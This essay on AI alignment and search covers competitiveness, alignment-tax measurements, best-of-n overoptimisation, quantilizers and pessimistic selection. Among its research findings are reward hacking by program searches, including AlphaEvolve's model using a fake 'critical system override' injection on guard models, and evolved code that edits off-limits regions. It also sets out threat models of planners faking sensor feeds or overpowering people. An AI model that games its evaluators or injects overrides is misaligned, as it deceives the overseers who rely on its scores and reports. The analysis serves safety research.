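The answer only partly succeeds. A reinforcement learner that practised on enough sentences, with good readers marking its work, would learn to translate without copying anyone, through the kind of optimisation that Christiano wants to match. An aligned version would need an overseer able to recognise a good translation, and a group of people who each see three words is unlikely to be able to do that. So translation is within his scope whenever the benchmark learns it by trial and error. Christiano nearly conceded something like this when he discussed a system that models how people judge translations and then searches for the one they would rate highest.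 He said this case might well be an insurmountable obstruction, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

A more stable boundary would count everything the trained network computes, including any search it has learned to do internally, and leave out whatever it sets up outside itself. This still excludes a lot. The agents of 2026 routinely write and run programs, and one that writes a route planner for a delivery company is using search that did not happen during its training. A careful human programmer would face the same decision about whether to trust the planner, so it is out of scope under Christiano's test. That is reasonable for deciding which problems alignment researchers should work on, but Premise 4 is about who gains influence, so the planner has to count there.

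### Whether parity is necessary

Some critics also doubt that anyone needs to meet Christiano's standard. He wanted alignment methods to be competitive, secure (working even in the worst case) and scalable (continuing to work as the underlying AI improves). Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, found these requirements very hard to satisfy and not strictly necessary for good outcomes. Christiano proposed relaxing them only if researchers found a fundamental obstacle. Shah mainly worried that the requirements could be impossible to meet without anyone being able to show it, so researchers could spend years on them for little benefit.

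In Shah's security example, researchers might try and fail for years to build an AI that they know to be robust, even though any AI they trained would in practice have been robust enough never to cause a catastrophe. The same could happen with competitiveness if a field that aimed for zero overhead neglected a method with a 30% overhead that society would have accepted. Shah was less confident in the underlying pessimism about conceptual research, because such work has occasionally been very important.

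Researchers also disagree about how much weight competitiveness deserves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for theoretical work on alignment, cares about it less than Paul Christiano does, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines success as people avoiding loss of control over superintelligent AI and gaining access to its main benefits, without reference to parity. A hospital that gets reliable diagnoses from an aligned system has the benefit even if an unaligned one would have been half the price. Christiano's standard is instead about whether the hospital's owners can hold on to their share of the economy.

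### Measured costs

Recent measurements deal mostly with learning, particularly the safety training that follows pretraining. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning, but counts the tax as zero if the score goes up.

The results vary a lot. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) took two open models and raised a setting that controls how strongly they are aligned, from 0 to 2. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 82.2 to 65.5, while Llama3.1-8B's fell only from 57.0 to 54.7. The paper calls the decline in reasoning slight, which is fair for Llama but not for Qwen's 17-point drop in mathematics. Both models improved on a test of truthfulness. In *QA-LIGN* (2025), safety training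 raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4.09% over the uncensored model.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. It cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which greater safety came with larger losses. The *QA-LIGN* result is a counterexample to the claim that this loss is inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language-model evaluations fail, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that one must reduce the other.

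The size of the loss depends largely on the method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several ways to reduce it, such as freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning or using safety examples with shorter chains of thought. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining data and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also counts complexity as part of the tax, because developers are less likely to adopt a method that is awkward to add to their existing training.

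An aligned model can have a tax of zero under these definitions and still be uncompetitive. Suppose a model scores 70 before safety training and 72 after it, but would have scored 76 if its developers had spent the same compute on more mathematics training. The measured tax is −2, but the model is 4 points behind a rival whose developers skipped safety training, which is the comparison Christiano had in mind.

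Outsiders can rarely make even the simpler comparison for commercial products, because companies usually release only the finished model, but they can count refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave deployed models 200 biological sequences to screen, of which 100 were benign and 100 stood in for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37 of the benign sequences and 57 of the toxin stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 benign sequences and 71 stand-ins, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. Refusing the toxin stand-ins also makes a model less useful, since the purpose of screening is to find toxins. But these refusals result from safeguards against misuse, and how often a model refuses doesn't show whether its motives are good.

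We can't tell from these figures whether overhead is sublinear, because that would require the same measurement on systems of very different sizes. For an earlier generation of models, Leike guessed that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and that most of this cost did not depend on the model's size. If the same work sufficed for a model ten times as expensive, the share would fall to 0.5–2%. But Leike also expected more capable models to need different techniques at some point, especially once their work becomes too difficult for people to evaluate unaided.

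## Why an aligned learned model can become unsafe under search

Alignment training usually aims at good behaviour on the inputs and tasks a model will normally meet. A search goes beyond these, and sometimes selects a candidate that the evaluator has badly overrated. Adding a search to a model that passes every ordinary test can therefore produce a system that regularly harms its users, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

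This can happen whether the learned model writes the candidates, as Finch's does, or scores them. A model may accurately score nearly all the plans people normally write, but the search may find an unusual one that it rates far too highly.

### Best-of-n sampling

In Finch's method, called best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* plans and Finch chooses the one with the best forecast. Suppose one plan in 10,000 contains a hidden penalty clause and gets a higher forecast than any plan without one. Finch will choose such a plan whenever the model writes at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. The probability is 0.01% for a single plan, 1% for 100 plans and 63% for 10,000.

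When Finch searches its usual 1,000 plans, the probability that a client gets a hidden clause is 9.5%, so if Finch has 50 clients, about five will get one. For Harrow, which doesn't search, the chance that even one of 50 clients gets a hidden clause is about 0.5%.

Searching also has benefits, which can be compared with its harms in dollars. Suppose an honest plan is worth between $0 and $100,000 to the client, with every value equally likely, and the forecast measures that value exactly. The best of *n* honest plans is then worth $100,000 × *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. A plan with a hidden clause costs the client $1 million.

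| Plans compared | Chance of a hidden clause | Average value to the client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | $49,900 |
| 30 | 0.3% | $93,500 |
| 100 | 1% | $88,100 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −$4,800 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −$595,000 |

Clients do best when Finch compares about 30 plans. Beyond that, plans without a hidden clause have little room left to improve, while the chance of a hidden clause keeps growing almost in proportion to the number of plans. The winning plan's forecast keeps rising as Finch compares more plans, even after clients' results start to get worse.

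Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. A buyer who reads 1,000 of the model's plans, picked at random, has a 90% chance of seeing no hidden clause. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in 10,000 has a hidden clause, the buyer would have to read about 30,000 plans without finding one.

The damage is limited, though, because best-of-*n* can only choose an output that appears among its *n* samples. It can therefore make any output at most *n* times as likely as it was. If the model wrote hidden clauses in only one in a million plans, the chance of choosing a plan with one from 100 samples would be below one in 10,000.

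### How far selection moves the outputs

Researchers often describe the effect of selection with a single number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of how much more likely it has become, then average over the outputs that the new system produces. A divergence of 0 means that nothing has changed. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is at most

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

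using natural logarithms. To see where this comes from, rank all the model's outputs by score, and let *u* be the fraction that score below a given output. For a single random output, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its probability density is *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The average logarithm of that density is log *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of log *u*), and the average of log *u* is −1/*n*.

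Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the evaluator prefers 1. Best-of-*n* soon gives 1 nearly every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with *n*. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice in *n* samples, as is usual with long texts.

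The bound is 3.6 for 100 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.2 for 10,000, growing by only about 2.3 each time *n* increases tenfold. A low divergence is some reassurance that the system has kept most of the original model's abilities. But divergence is an average, so it is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Some other method with a divergence of 3.6 could produce the hidden clause 47% of the time, whereas best-of-100 produces it 1% of the time. The limit of *n* times the original probability is a much better guide to that risk.

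### Experiments with imperfect reward models

The decline in the last rows of the table depends on invented numbers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of the real effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. They then used a proxy to select answers and checked how the gold model scored them.

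The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-*n* closely followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The α term gives the early gain from selection, and β determines how soon errors overtake it. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). To take made-up values, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is a score of 1 at about 150 samples, and by 60,000 samples the score is down to 0.66.

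Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

Independent bell-curve errors, as in the earlier example, could not make the gold score fall by themselves. They say it falls, instead of levelling off, mainly because of answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of the answers it has seen, and then give high scores to absurdly long ones.

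Larger proxies had a smaller β, so with a better evaluator the gold score falls later and less sharply. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers with a 6-billion-parameter one made the answers better from the start, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This suggests that improving the generator does not substitute for improving the evaluator.

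The experiment used a gold reward model in place of human judges, so it leaves out the error that comes from the gap between what people approve of and what they really want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the result depends on the amount of preference data, which a developer would need when deciding how many human judgements to buy.

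Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, that as *n* grows, the average true reward under best-of-*n* changes direction at most once. They call reward hacking inevitable, but the theorem also allows the true reward to rise forever or to fall from the start. The result is useful to a developer who can get true scores for a sample of outputs, because any peak they find is the only one.

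In one of their experiments, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy agree with the true reward everywhere except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Even when the two disagreed on only the top 5%, a less greedy selection rule earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-*n* from around 50 samples onward. The best of 50 samples comes from the top 5% about 92% of the time, so the proxy was wrong about nearly all the responses that best-of-*n* selected, even though it was right about 95% of responses overall.

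Khalaf and colleagues then trained small proxies on the preferences of an established reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to choose among as many as 12,600 responses per prompt. True reward again rose and then fell. But the model that wrote the responses had only 1.4 billion parameters and the proxies 44 million, so we can't tell from this experiment where true reward would peak for the systems of 2026.

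Mathematics gives a cleaner test because answers can be checked without a stand-in for human judgement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) ran best-of-*n* on GSM8K with several standard reward models. Accuracy rose and then fell as *n* increased, but it kept rising when the score included a penalty for unusual-looking responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also examines whether a better selection rule could make performance improve steadily with more computing power. The decline may therefore come from greedy selection with an imperfect evaluator rather than from search in general.

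### Program searches that exploit their own tests

A test written in code contains no learned judgement, so it might seem safer than a reward model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve relies on such tests. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. A language model writes variations on the better programs found so far, the evaluator scores them, and the next round builds on the best.

Developers have good reason to run searches like this. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One problem was to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110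 points and suspected 112 was possible, but many months of attempts had failed. Given some advice about the likely symmetry of the answer, AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days.

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluator. Some flaws came from checking a condition at a limited number of points. If a function has to be positive everywhere, and the evaluator checks 1,000 points, a function that dips below zero between them will pass. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the search could have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders, so the evaluator counted only contacts inside a fixed box.

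In one case, AlphaEvolve had to write a program to solve a logic puzzle with three guards, played by cheap language models. One guard always lies, one always tells the truth, and one is honest or not depending on the question. The program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening one of three doors, the best of which hid $110. The search found a logically perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average because the models often answered wrongly when asked questions of the form "If I were to ask you …, would you say yes?"

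Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The language model inside AlphaEvolve then explicitly proposed attacking the simulation with a prompt injection, which is text that overrides a model's instructions. One version included a message that a system error required the guard to answer truthfully for a while, and it earned $103. The last version included an announcement of a "critical system override" suspending the guard's personality, and it earned the full $110.

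The guards were ordinary models that followed their instructions, imperfectly, when asked ordinary questions. Through repeated scoring and rewriting, AlphaEvolve found a question that made them abandon those instructions. Nobody had trained the guards to resist this or told AlphaEvolve that it was forbidden. This example is small and harmless, but the same loop could be run against a model that approves payments.

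Such exploits are common in everyday use. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, and calls reward hacking a frequent failure pattern. One participant said that when a search seemed to be doing well, it was often "cheating." One program defined a new kind of list with its own meaning of "length", which would defeat any test that relied on a list's reported length being correct. An AI critic in the interface checked for known loopholes before each experiment and caught many, but new ones kept appearing during the runs.

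Some exploits need no ingenuity. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space runs short. One evolved program contained a step that did nothing, and it passed because the evaluator never checked whether the number of items kept matched the space available. A later program scored well after changing code that was meant to be off limits. The standard prompt hadn't mentioned the markers showing which code the model could change, so even a perfectly aligned model might have done the same.

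Search can also exploit a language model used as the judge. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment by Pourcel and colleagues in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, to collect puzzles for every combination of skills. The first model began adding comments at the top of simple scripts claiming that they needed advanced techniques, and the second labelled the puzzles accordingly.

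Training against a judge can have similar results. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent trained by reinforcement learning filled its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this exploit.

Evolutionary search can also find exploits that independent sampling would almost never reach, because it builds on partial successes. Suppose an exploit requires three unusual changes to a program, each of which the model makes once in 100 attempts. Independent sampling will produce all three about once in a million attempts. If each change raises the score by itself, a search that keeps the best program so far needs only about 300 attempts. The rule that selection makes an output at most *n* times as likely doesn't apply here, because each round starts from what the last one found. The guards' puzzle shows this kind of progress,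 from $83 to $110 in steps of a few dollars.

A single exploit can also dominate the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a program with an inflated score may become the parent of most later programs, and the search then produces little except variations on the exploit.

These searches are large enough for rare errors to matter. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that a run takes tens of thousands of calls to a language model. With 20,000 independent candidates, an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 has an 86% chance of appearing at least once. The paper also finds that independent sampling often matches evolution with far less computation, so the simple best-of-*n* calculation is still relevant to how people may search in practice.

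### Would a sensible agent search this way?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the danger comes from an unwise and avoidable design. Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard. A child who cares about her judgement gains by fooling her, but one who cares about working hard has no reason to fool her and gains nothing from her mistakes.

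An agent of the second kind compares plans without searching for the one with the highest possible score. Turner reports usually considering at most three plans. Such an agent would also avoid ideas likely to confuse its judgement, because a confused agent gets less of what it wants. A system that maximises over all plans has to spend effort both finding flaws in its evaluator and defending the evaluator against them, which Turner considers wasteful and dangerous.

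The best-of-*n* numbers support much of this. If one plan in 10,000 is deceptive, as before, an agent that considers three plans per decision will make about three bad decisions in 10,000, while one that considers 10,000 plans per decision will make about 6,300.

A critic replied that three is still more than zero. People search only a little, the critic argued, and they still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. An AI that matched the abilities of a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and could encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner accepted that such an agent might sometimes be fooled, but thought it would be much safer than one that benefits from being fooled.

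In practice, though, the agent often doesn't decide how much to search. Finch's model may care about supermarkets in the way Turner recommends, and might stop after three plans on its own. But ordinary code outside the model has it generate 1,000 plans and keeps the one with the highest forecast. Best-of-*n* and AlphaEvolve both work like this, so they maximise over a large set of candidates regardless of the model's values.

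The model's motives still affect the result, because they affect how often it writes a deceptive plan. Suppose a model motivated by high scores writes a deceptive plan once in every ten attempts, and a model motivated by good planning writes one by accident once in every 10,000. With ten samples, the search picks a deceptive plan 65% of the time from the first model and 0.1% of the time from the second. Turner's advice could therefore prevent many failures, perhaps including the deliberate attack on the guards, but not failures like the memory program's, where the model may not have detected the problem. A large enough search will eventually find mistakes of that kind.

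The critic also thought that an AI that doesn't maximise would lose to one that does in a fair competition, while Turner thought the opposite. Each is right about a different kind of task. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* explains that in mathematics, a computation or an expert can confirm that a result is correct. Anyone can check 112 points on a grid, but an agent that stopped after three ideas would be very unlikely to find them. The critic is right about tasks like this, where a developer who gives up heavy search falls behind.

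When the evaluator is unreliable, the experiments support Turner, because beyond some point more search makes the results worse. A developer who knew where that point was would stop there out of self-interest, but the score doesn't show where it is. Finch would see its forecasts keep improving from 30 plans to 10,000, and would learn of the losses only when the penalties came due.

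## What an aligned version of search would have to do

Finch could avoid most of the damage by comparing 30 plans instead of 1,000, but it would miss the better plans that a larger search could find. An aligned counterpart to search would have to find nearly all of those plans without favouring harmful ones. Christiano approached the problem through his best-known benchmark, the AlphaZero-like planner, which he described in March 2018.

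### The planner and its two failures

The planner has three learned parts, which its developers train at the same time:

- a world model, which predicts what the system's sensors will show after each action;
- a reward function, which predicts the score people would give to a sequence of actions and observations;
- a policy and value function, which AlphaZero's loop of tree search and imitation trains.

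The world model and the reward function do what the rules do in chess. To train the reward function, people score the sequences that the system has rated highest so far.

Suppose a company uses such a planner to run a warehouse, and people score it by watching camera footage. The planner can get a high score by keeping the shelves full or by showing the cameras a picture of full shelves. Christiano expects faking the picture to be easier in general, because the world is subject to many more constraints than a video signal. Also reviewing the planner's actions would help only while people can follow the plan. A capable system could, for example, cooperate with an outside attacker who corrupts the cameras later. Since the planner searches for whatever scores well, it also searches for attacks that reviewers will miss.

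Christiano considered two ways to define a better reward and thought neither would work. The first was to reward the system for keeping people in control, but it is very hard to tell whether people are in control or only feel they are. One test would be whether people eventually get what they want, but that leads to the second way, rewarding good outcomes, which requires people to judge whole futures under conditions they have never experienced.

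The other failure is in the policy and value function. Many different networks would do equally well in training, and some of them would have the wrong goals. If training produced one of those, the tree search would use its full power to optimize for the wrong goals in a new situation.

Both failures can get worse if the reward function overrates unfamiliar observations. Christiano points out that the planner can reach the strangest observations only by controlling what its sensors show, so the errors it finds will tend to reward it for taking control. Developers can correct each error they discover, but the remaining errors may require more and more control to exploit. In the worst case, the system exploits an error that it can reach only by physically overpowering people.

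### Bad behaviour must never pay

Christiano's safer variant would use amplification, so that a person with many copies of the model judges the planner's behaviour, along with training methods meant to prevent bad behaviour even in rare situations. He leaves "bad" undefined, though his leading candidate is incorrigible behaviour, meaning behaviour that resists correction by people. Safety then depends on three conditions:

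1. Amplification must not turn well-behaved copies into a badly behaved group.
2. Training must reliably eliminate bad behaviour from the finished model.
3. Bad behaviour must never earn a higher reward because it is bad.

The last condition matters most for search, and the word "because" in it is important. Suppose again that one in 10,000 of the model's plans contains a hidden penalty clause. If the clause has no effect on the forecast, a plan with a clause can still win, perhaps for its excellent delivery routes, but the chance that the winner contains a clause stays at one in 10,000 however many plans Finch compares. If the clause instead raises the forecast above that of every honest plan, the chance is 9.5% when Finch compares 1,000 plans.

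The condition therefore allows an evaluator to make mistakes, as long as they don't favour bad plans. It can undervalue good plans or misjudge delivery costs at random, which makes the search less useful but not more dangerous. The condition is still demanding, because the evaluator has to detect whatever makes a plan bad whenever that same feature would raise the plan's score.

### Amplification as a form of search

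To match the planner, amplification also has to be as powerful as a tree search. In the discussion of Christiano's prize announcement, one commenter explained how this might work when the task is to find a string of 0s and 1s that passes some test. There are about a million 20-bit strings, and each extra bit doubles the number.

In the first round, copies of a model search short strings exhaustively. Developers then train a new model to solve the short problems quickly, and copies of the new model search slightly longer strings. If each model learns which parts of the search it can skip, training never requires an exhaustive search at the final length.

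Christiano compared this to AlphaZero's training loop. He wrote that if alignment were no concern, one could put an exponential search inside the amplification step, and the method would have the same structure as reinforcement learning. The hard part is doing this without introducing harmful optimisation.

Dai objected that copies of a model may be unable to reuse what the model has learned. Suppose the test depends on a second string *t*, and the model has learned that the first bit of the answer nearly always shows whether *t* has an odd or even number of 1s. The top copy receives a problem one bit longer than any it has solved, and asks one copy to find an answer that starts with 0 and another to find one that starts with 1. Knowing the likely first bit doesn't help either of them, because their questions already specify it. The top copy can't apply the shortcut itself, because it can't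 inspect its own network to find out what the shortcut is.

The commenter suggested adding a question about how likely a search of each branch is to succeed, so that the top copy can search the likelier branch first. The model can learn to answer this from past searches, so the shortcut affects its estimates even though nobody has stated it. The average search is faster, though the worst case is as slow as before. AlphaZero's value estimates help its tree search in much the same way.

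How much this helps depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If they always point to the right branch, a 20-bit problem takes 20 choices instead of a million trials. If they are right 95% of the time at each choice, one pass down the tree succeeds about 36% of the time for 20 bits and 0.6% of the time for 100 bits. Longer problems therefore need better estimates or a lot of backtracking.

Dai then asked about a different kind of shortcut, such as running a particular algorithm on *t* to produce a list of guesses. Branch estimates would capture this poorly. The commenter replied that the model needs only enough reusable shortcuts to search a little deeper each round, just as AlphaGo did not need every rule of thumb that human experts use. But they accepted that, at some levels of ability, an unaligned learner might solve problems that an aligned one couldn't, and that imperfectly learned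 shortcuts might cause their own alignment problems.

In a search over strings, a bad estimate only wastes time, because an exact test decides whether the final answer is correct. But a search over purchasing plans could favour long contracts because their forecasts are high, and those forecasts could be high because of the hidden clauses. So even if amplification matches the power of tree search, it still needs an evaluator that does not reward bad behaviour.

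### A box that finds the best option

*Aligning a toy model of optimization* (Christiano, 2019) simplifies the problem further. It imagines a magic box, Opt, that takes a program *U* which scores strings of *n* bits, and returns the string with the highest score:

Opt(*U*) = argmaxₓ *U*(*x*).

Trying every string would take 2ⁿ evaluations of *U*, but the box uses only as much compute as *n* evaluations. For 100-bit strings, that is 100 evaluations instead of about 10³⁰. The box is a rough model of machine learning, which finds a good network among an enormous number of possible ones. Nobody expects to build a box that works this well for every *U*.

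Two calls to the box are enough to build a powerful unaligned AI:

1. Developers collect data from many sensors, including a channel that reports a reward. They let *x* be a program and *U*(*x*) its accuracy in predicting the data. The box returns a world model *M*.
2. They let *x* be a policy and *U*(*x*) the reward it earns when it interacts with *M*. The box returns a policy π that earns as much as possible.

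If π plans far ahead, it may acquire influence to secure its reward. An aligned AI would have to acquire influence as effectively as π does, but use it to give people security and time to reflect. It would also have to stay responsive to their instructions. Christiano would again prefer a sublinear overhead, but here he would accept at most a constant factor.

The aligned AI must also use the box, because otherwise it would need 10³⁰ evaluations where its rival needs 100. But amplification trains a sequence of models, each of which helps score the next, so each round needs its own call to the box. Twenty rounds would take at least 20 calls, compared with the rival's two.

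Christiano mentions one way to reduce this overhead. If a group of 50-bit policies oversees a 100-bit policy, a group of 25-bit policies oversees those, and so on, the calls take 100 + 50 + 25 + … evaluations, which is less than 200, so the overhead is at most a factor of two. He still thought a solution would more likely avoid anything like amplification.

Ordinary training is more flexible than the box because gradient descent improves a network in many small steps. The current network can help score the next step, so amplification doesn't need a separate training run for each round. A commenter asked why a step that improves the network at its task wouldn't make it worse at scoring. Christiano suggested training the network on both, perhaps with half the weight on each. He noted that the scoring questions would keep changing, and that learning both jobs must not be much harder than learning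 one.

For the box itself, Christiano hoped to find a second policy, π⁺, that answers questions using everything π knows. If π had discovered that clauses in the thirteenth month raise the reward, π⁺ would tell anyone who asked. People could then ask π⁺ what to do, and so use π's knowledge without adopting its goal. For this to be competitive, π⁺ must be only slightly more complicated than π. Christiano admitted that "everything π knows" is vague. He meant roughly what an ideal reasoner would believe after learning that π earns a high reward. He had no scoring program that would make the box return such a policy.

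### What the box can check

The box would be extremely good at finding faults. If developers have a program *B* that measures how badly a policy behaves on any input, they can ask the box for the input with the highest value of *B*. If the policy behaves acceptably on that input, it behaves acceptably on every input. With 100-bit inputs, 100 evaluations would cover about 10³⁰ cases, while the buyer at Finch had to read 30,000 plans to be fairly confident about a risk of one in 10,000.

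Developers could search for a policy, then search for an input that makes it behave badly, and refuse to run the policy if the second search finds one. In the worst case, they are left with a system that does nothing.

A policy with no bad inputs is harder to find than a bad input. The developers would have to score each candidate policy by its own worst input, and finding that input takes a call to the box. But *U* must be an ordinary program, so it can't call the box. The box solves problems in the complexity class NP, which are about whether some *x* passes a test, but the developers need to determine whether some policy passes a test for every *x*, which is a problem in the class Σ₂P.

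They could alternate between the two searches. After finding a policy and its worst input, they would add that input to a list, search for a policy that does well on the whole list, and repeat. Each round takes two calls, which is as many as the unaligned AI makes in total, and a few rounds may not be enough.

All of this depends on having *B*. A commenter worried about a deceptive policy that behaves well only on the inputs people can test. Christiano replied that if people can test every input, such a policy either behaves well everywhere, which is fine, or gets caught. The commenter doubted that anyone could write a program that recognises bad behaviour on every input. Christiano hoped to get most of that program from the box rather than write it by hand, and he thought that developers who couldn't test individual inputs couldn't specify a good reward either. The disagreement is again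 about the evaluator. With a reliable one, the box would make an AI safer as well as more capable.

Christiano thought the toy problem was worth studying even if it has no solution. A proof that none exists would be slightly bad news for aligning machine learning, but it would show what a solution to the real problem must look like. A commenter warned that there might be neither a solution nor a clear proof that none exists. Cryptographers, for instance, often can't prove that a cipher is secure, so they have to rely on many capable people having failed to break it.

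### Quantilizers

A more modest approach is to limit how strongly the search favours high scores. Taylor proposed one such rule, quantilization. A *q*-quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, with each action weighted by its probability under γ. When *q* is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it approaches an ordinary maximiser.

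The rule never makes any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ. Suppose each action *a* has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), which is never negative. If *P* is the quantilizer's distribution, then

Σ *P*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*).

An agent that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution. This limit holds for any costs, known or unknown. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that no other strategy with the same limit on costs does better.

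Finch could apply the rule by generating 1,000 plans and picking at random from the top 50. On the earlier assumptions, a client would get a hidden clause 0.2% of the time, compared with 9.5% when Finch takes the top plan. The average value to the client would be about $95,300, slightly better than any version of best-of-*n*. Best-of-20 also makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely, but it is worth only about $93,000. Generating more plans would not increase the quantilizer's risk, because it would still pick at random from the top 5%.

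The same limit applies to good plans. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer that picks from the top 5% will solve it at most 2% of the time. Ordinary search that tests 2,500 attempts will solve it 92% of the time. To do as well, the quantilizer would have to pick from roughly the top 0.1%, and could then make a harmful action about 900 times as likely. Quantilizers therefore give up most of the benefit of search on problems where good answers are rare, which are the problems where a rival gains most by searching.

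The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent picks from the top 10% ten times, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be without this selection. MIRI says that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. It also says that much depends on the base distribution. For example, if Finch's model wrote a deceptive plan once in every ten attempts, and those plans got the highest forecasts, picking from the top 10% would give a deceptive plan every time.

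A quantilizer doesn't meet Christiano's condition on rewards, because a hidden clause still raises a plan's rank. Quantilizing only limits how much more often such a plan gets chosen.

### Pessimistic selection

Two more recent methods use the principle of pessimism, which means giving less credit to high scores where the evaluator may be wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a rule that resembles a quantilizer with a gradual cutoff. If π(*y*) is the probability that the model writes answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) is the evaluator's score, the rule looks for the distribution *p* that maximises

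average score under *p* − β × ½ × average of (*p*(*y*)/π(*y*) − 1)²,

where the second average is over the model's usual answers. The penalty grows as *p* moves away from what the model would normally write, and a larger β makes the rule more cautious. The solution multiplies the probability of each answer by (*r*(*y*) − λ)/β if its score is above a cutoff λ, and by zero otherwise. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8 and the highest-scoring answers become ten times as likely.

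In practice, the algorithm samples *N* answers to estimate the cutoff, then accepts or rejects answers at random according to these weights. Best-of-*n* uses a single number to set both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. The pessimistic rule sets them separately, so for a fixed β its guaranteed performance does not fall as *N* grows.

The paper also proves a limit on every method that chooses answers using the same kind of evaluator. Let ε be the evaluator's typical error (the root mean square) on the model's usual answers, and let *C* measure how rare the desired answers are. If one answer in a million is correct and all the correct ones are equally good, *C* is a million. Any method will then, in some cases, fall short of the desired answers by at least

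¼ × √(*C*ε²).

With ε = 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.25. The pessimistic rule matches this limit up to a constant factor if its users choose β well, but the right choice depends on quantities they may not know. Best-of-*n* can do worse even with the ideal number of samples. A better selection rule can't remove the limit, so safe search for very rare answers needs a more accurate evaluator or a model that produces good answers more often.

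The paper's experiments gave each method up to 8,192 answers per question. With Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-*n* reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the model's unaided answers, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-*n* raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

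*From Curiosity to Caution* criticises this rule as too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers equally, including the ones that really are better. It subtracts a separate penalty from each answer's score instead. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. If it predicts them poorly for a new answer, that answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so the penalty is large.

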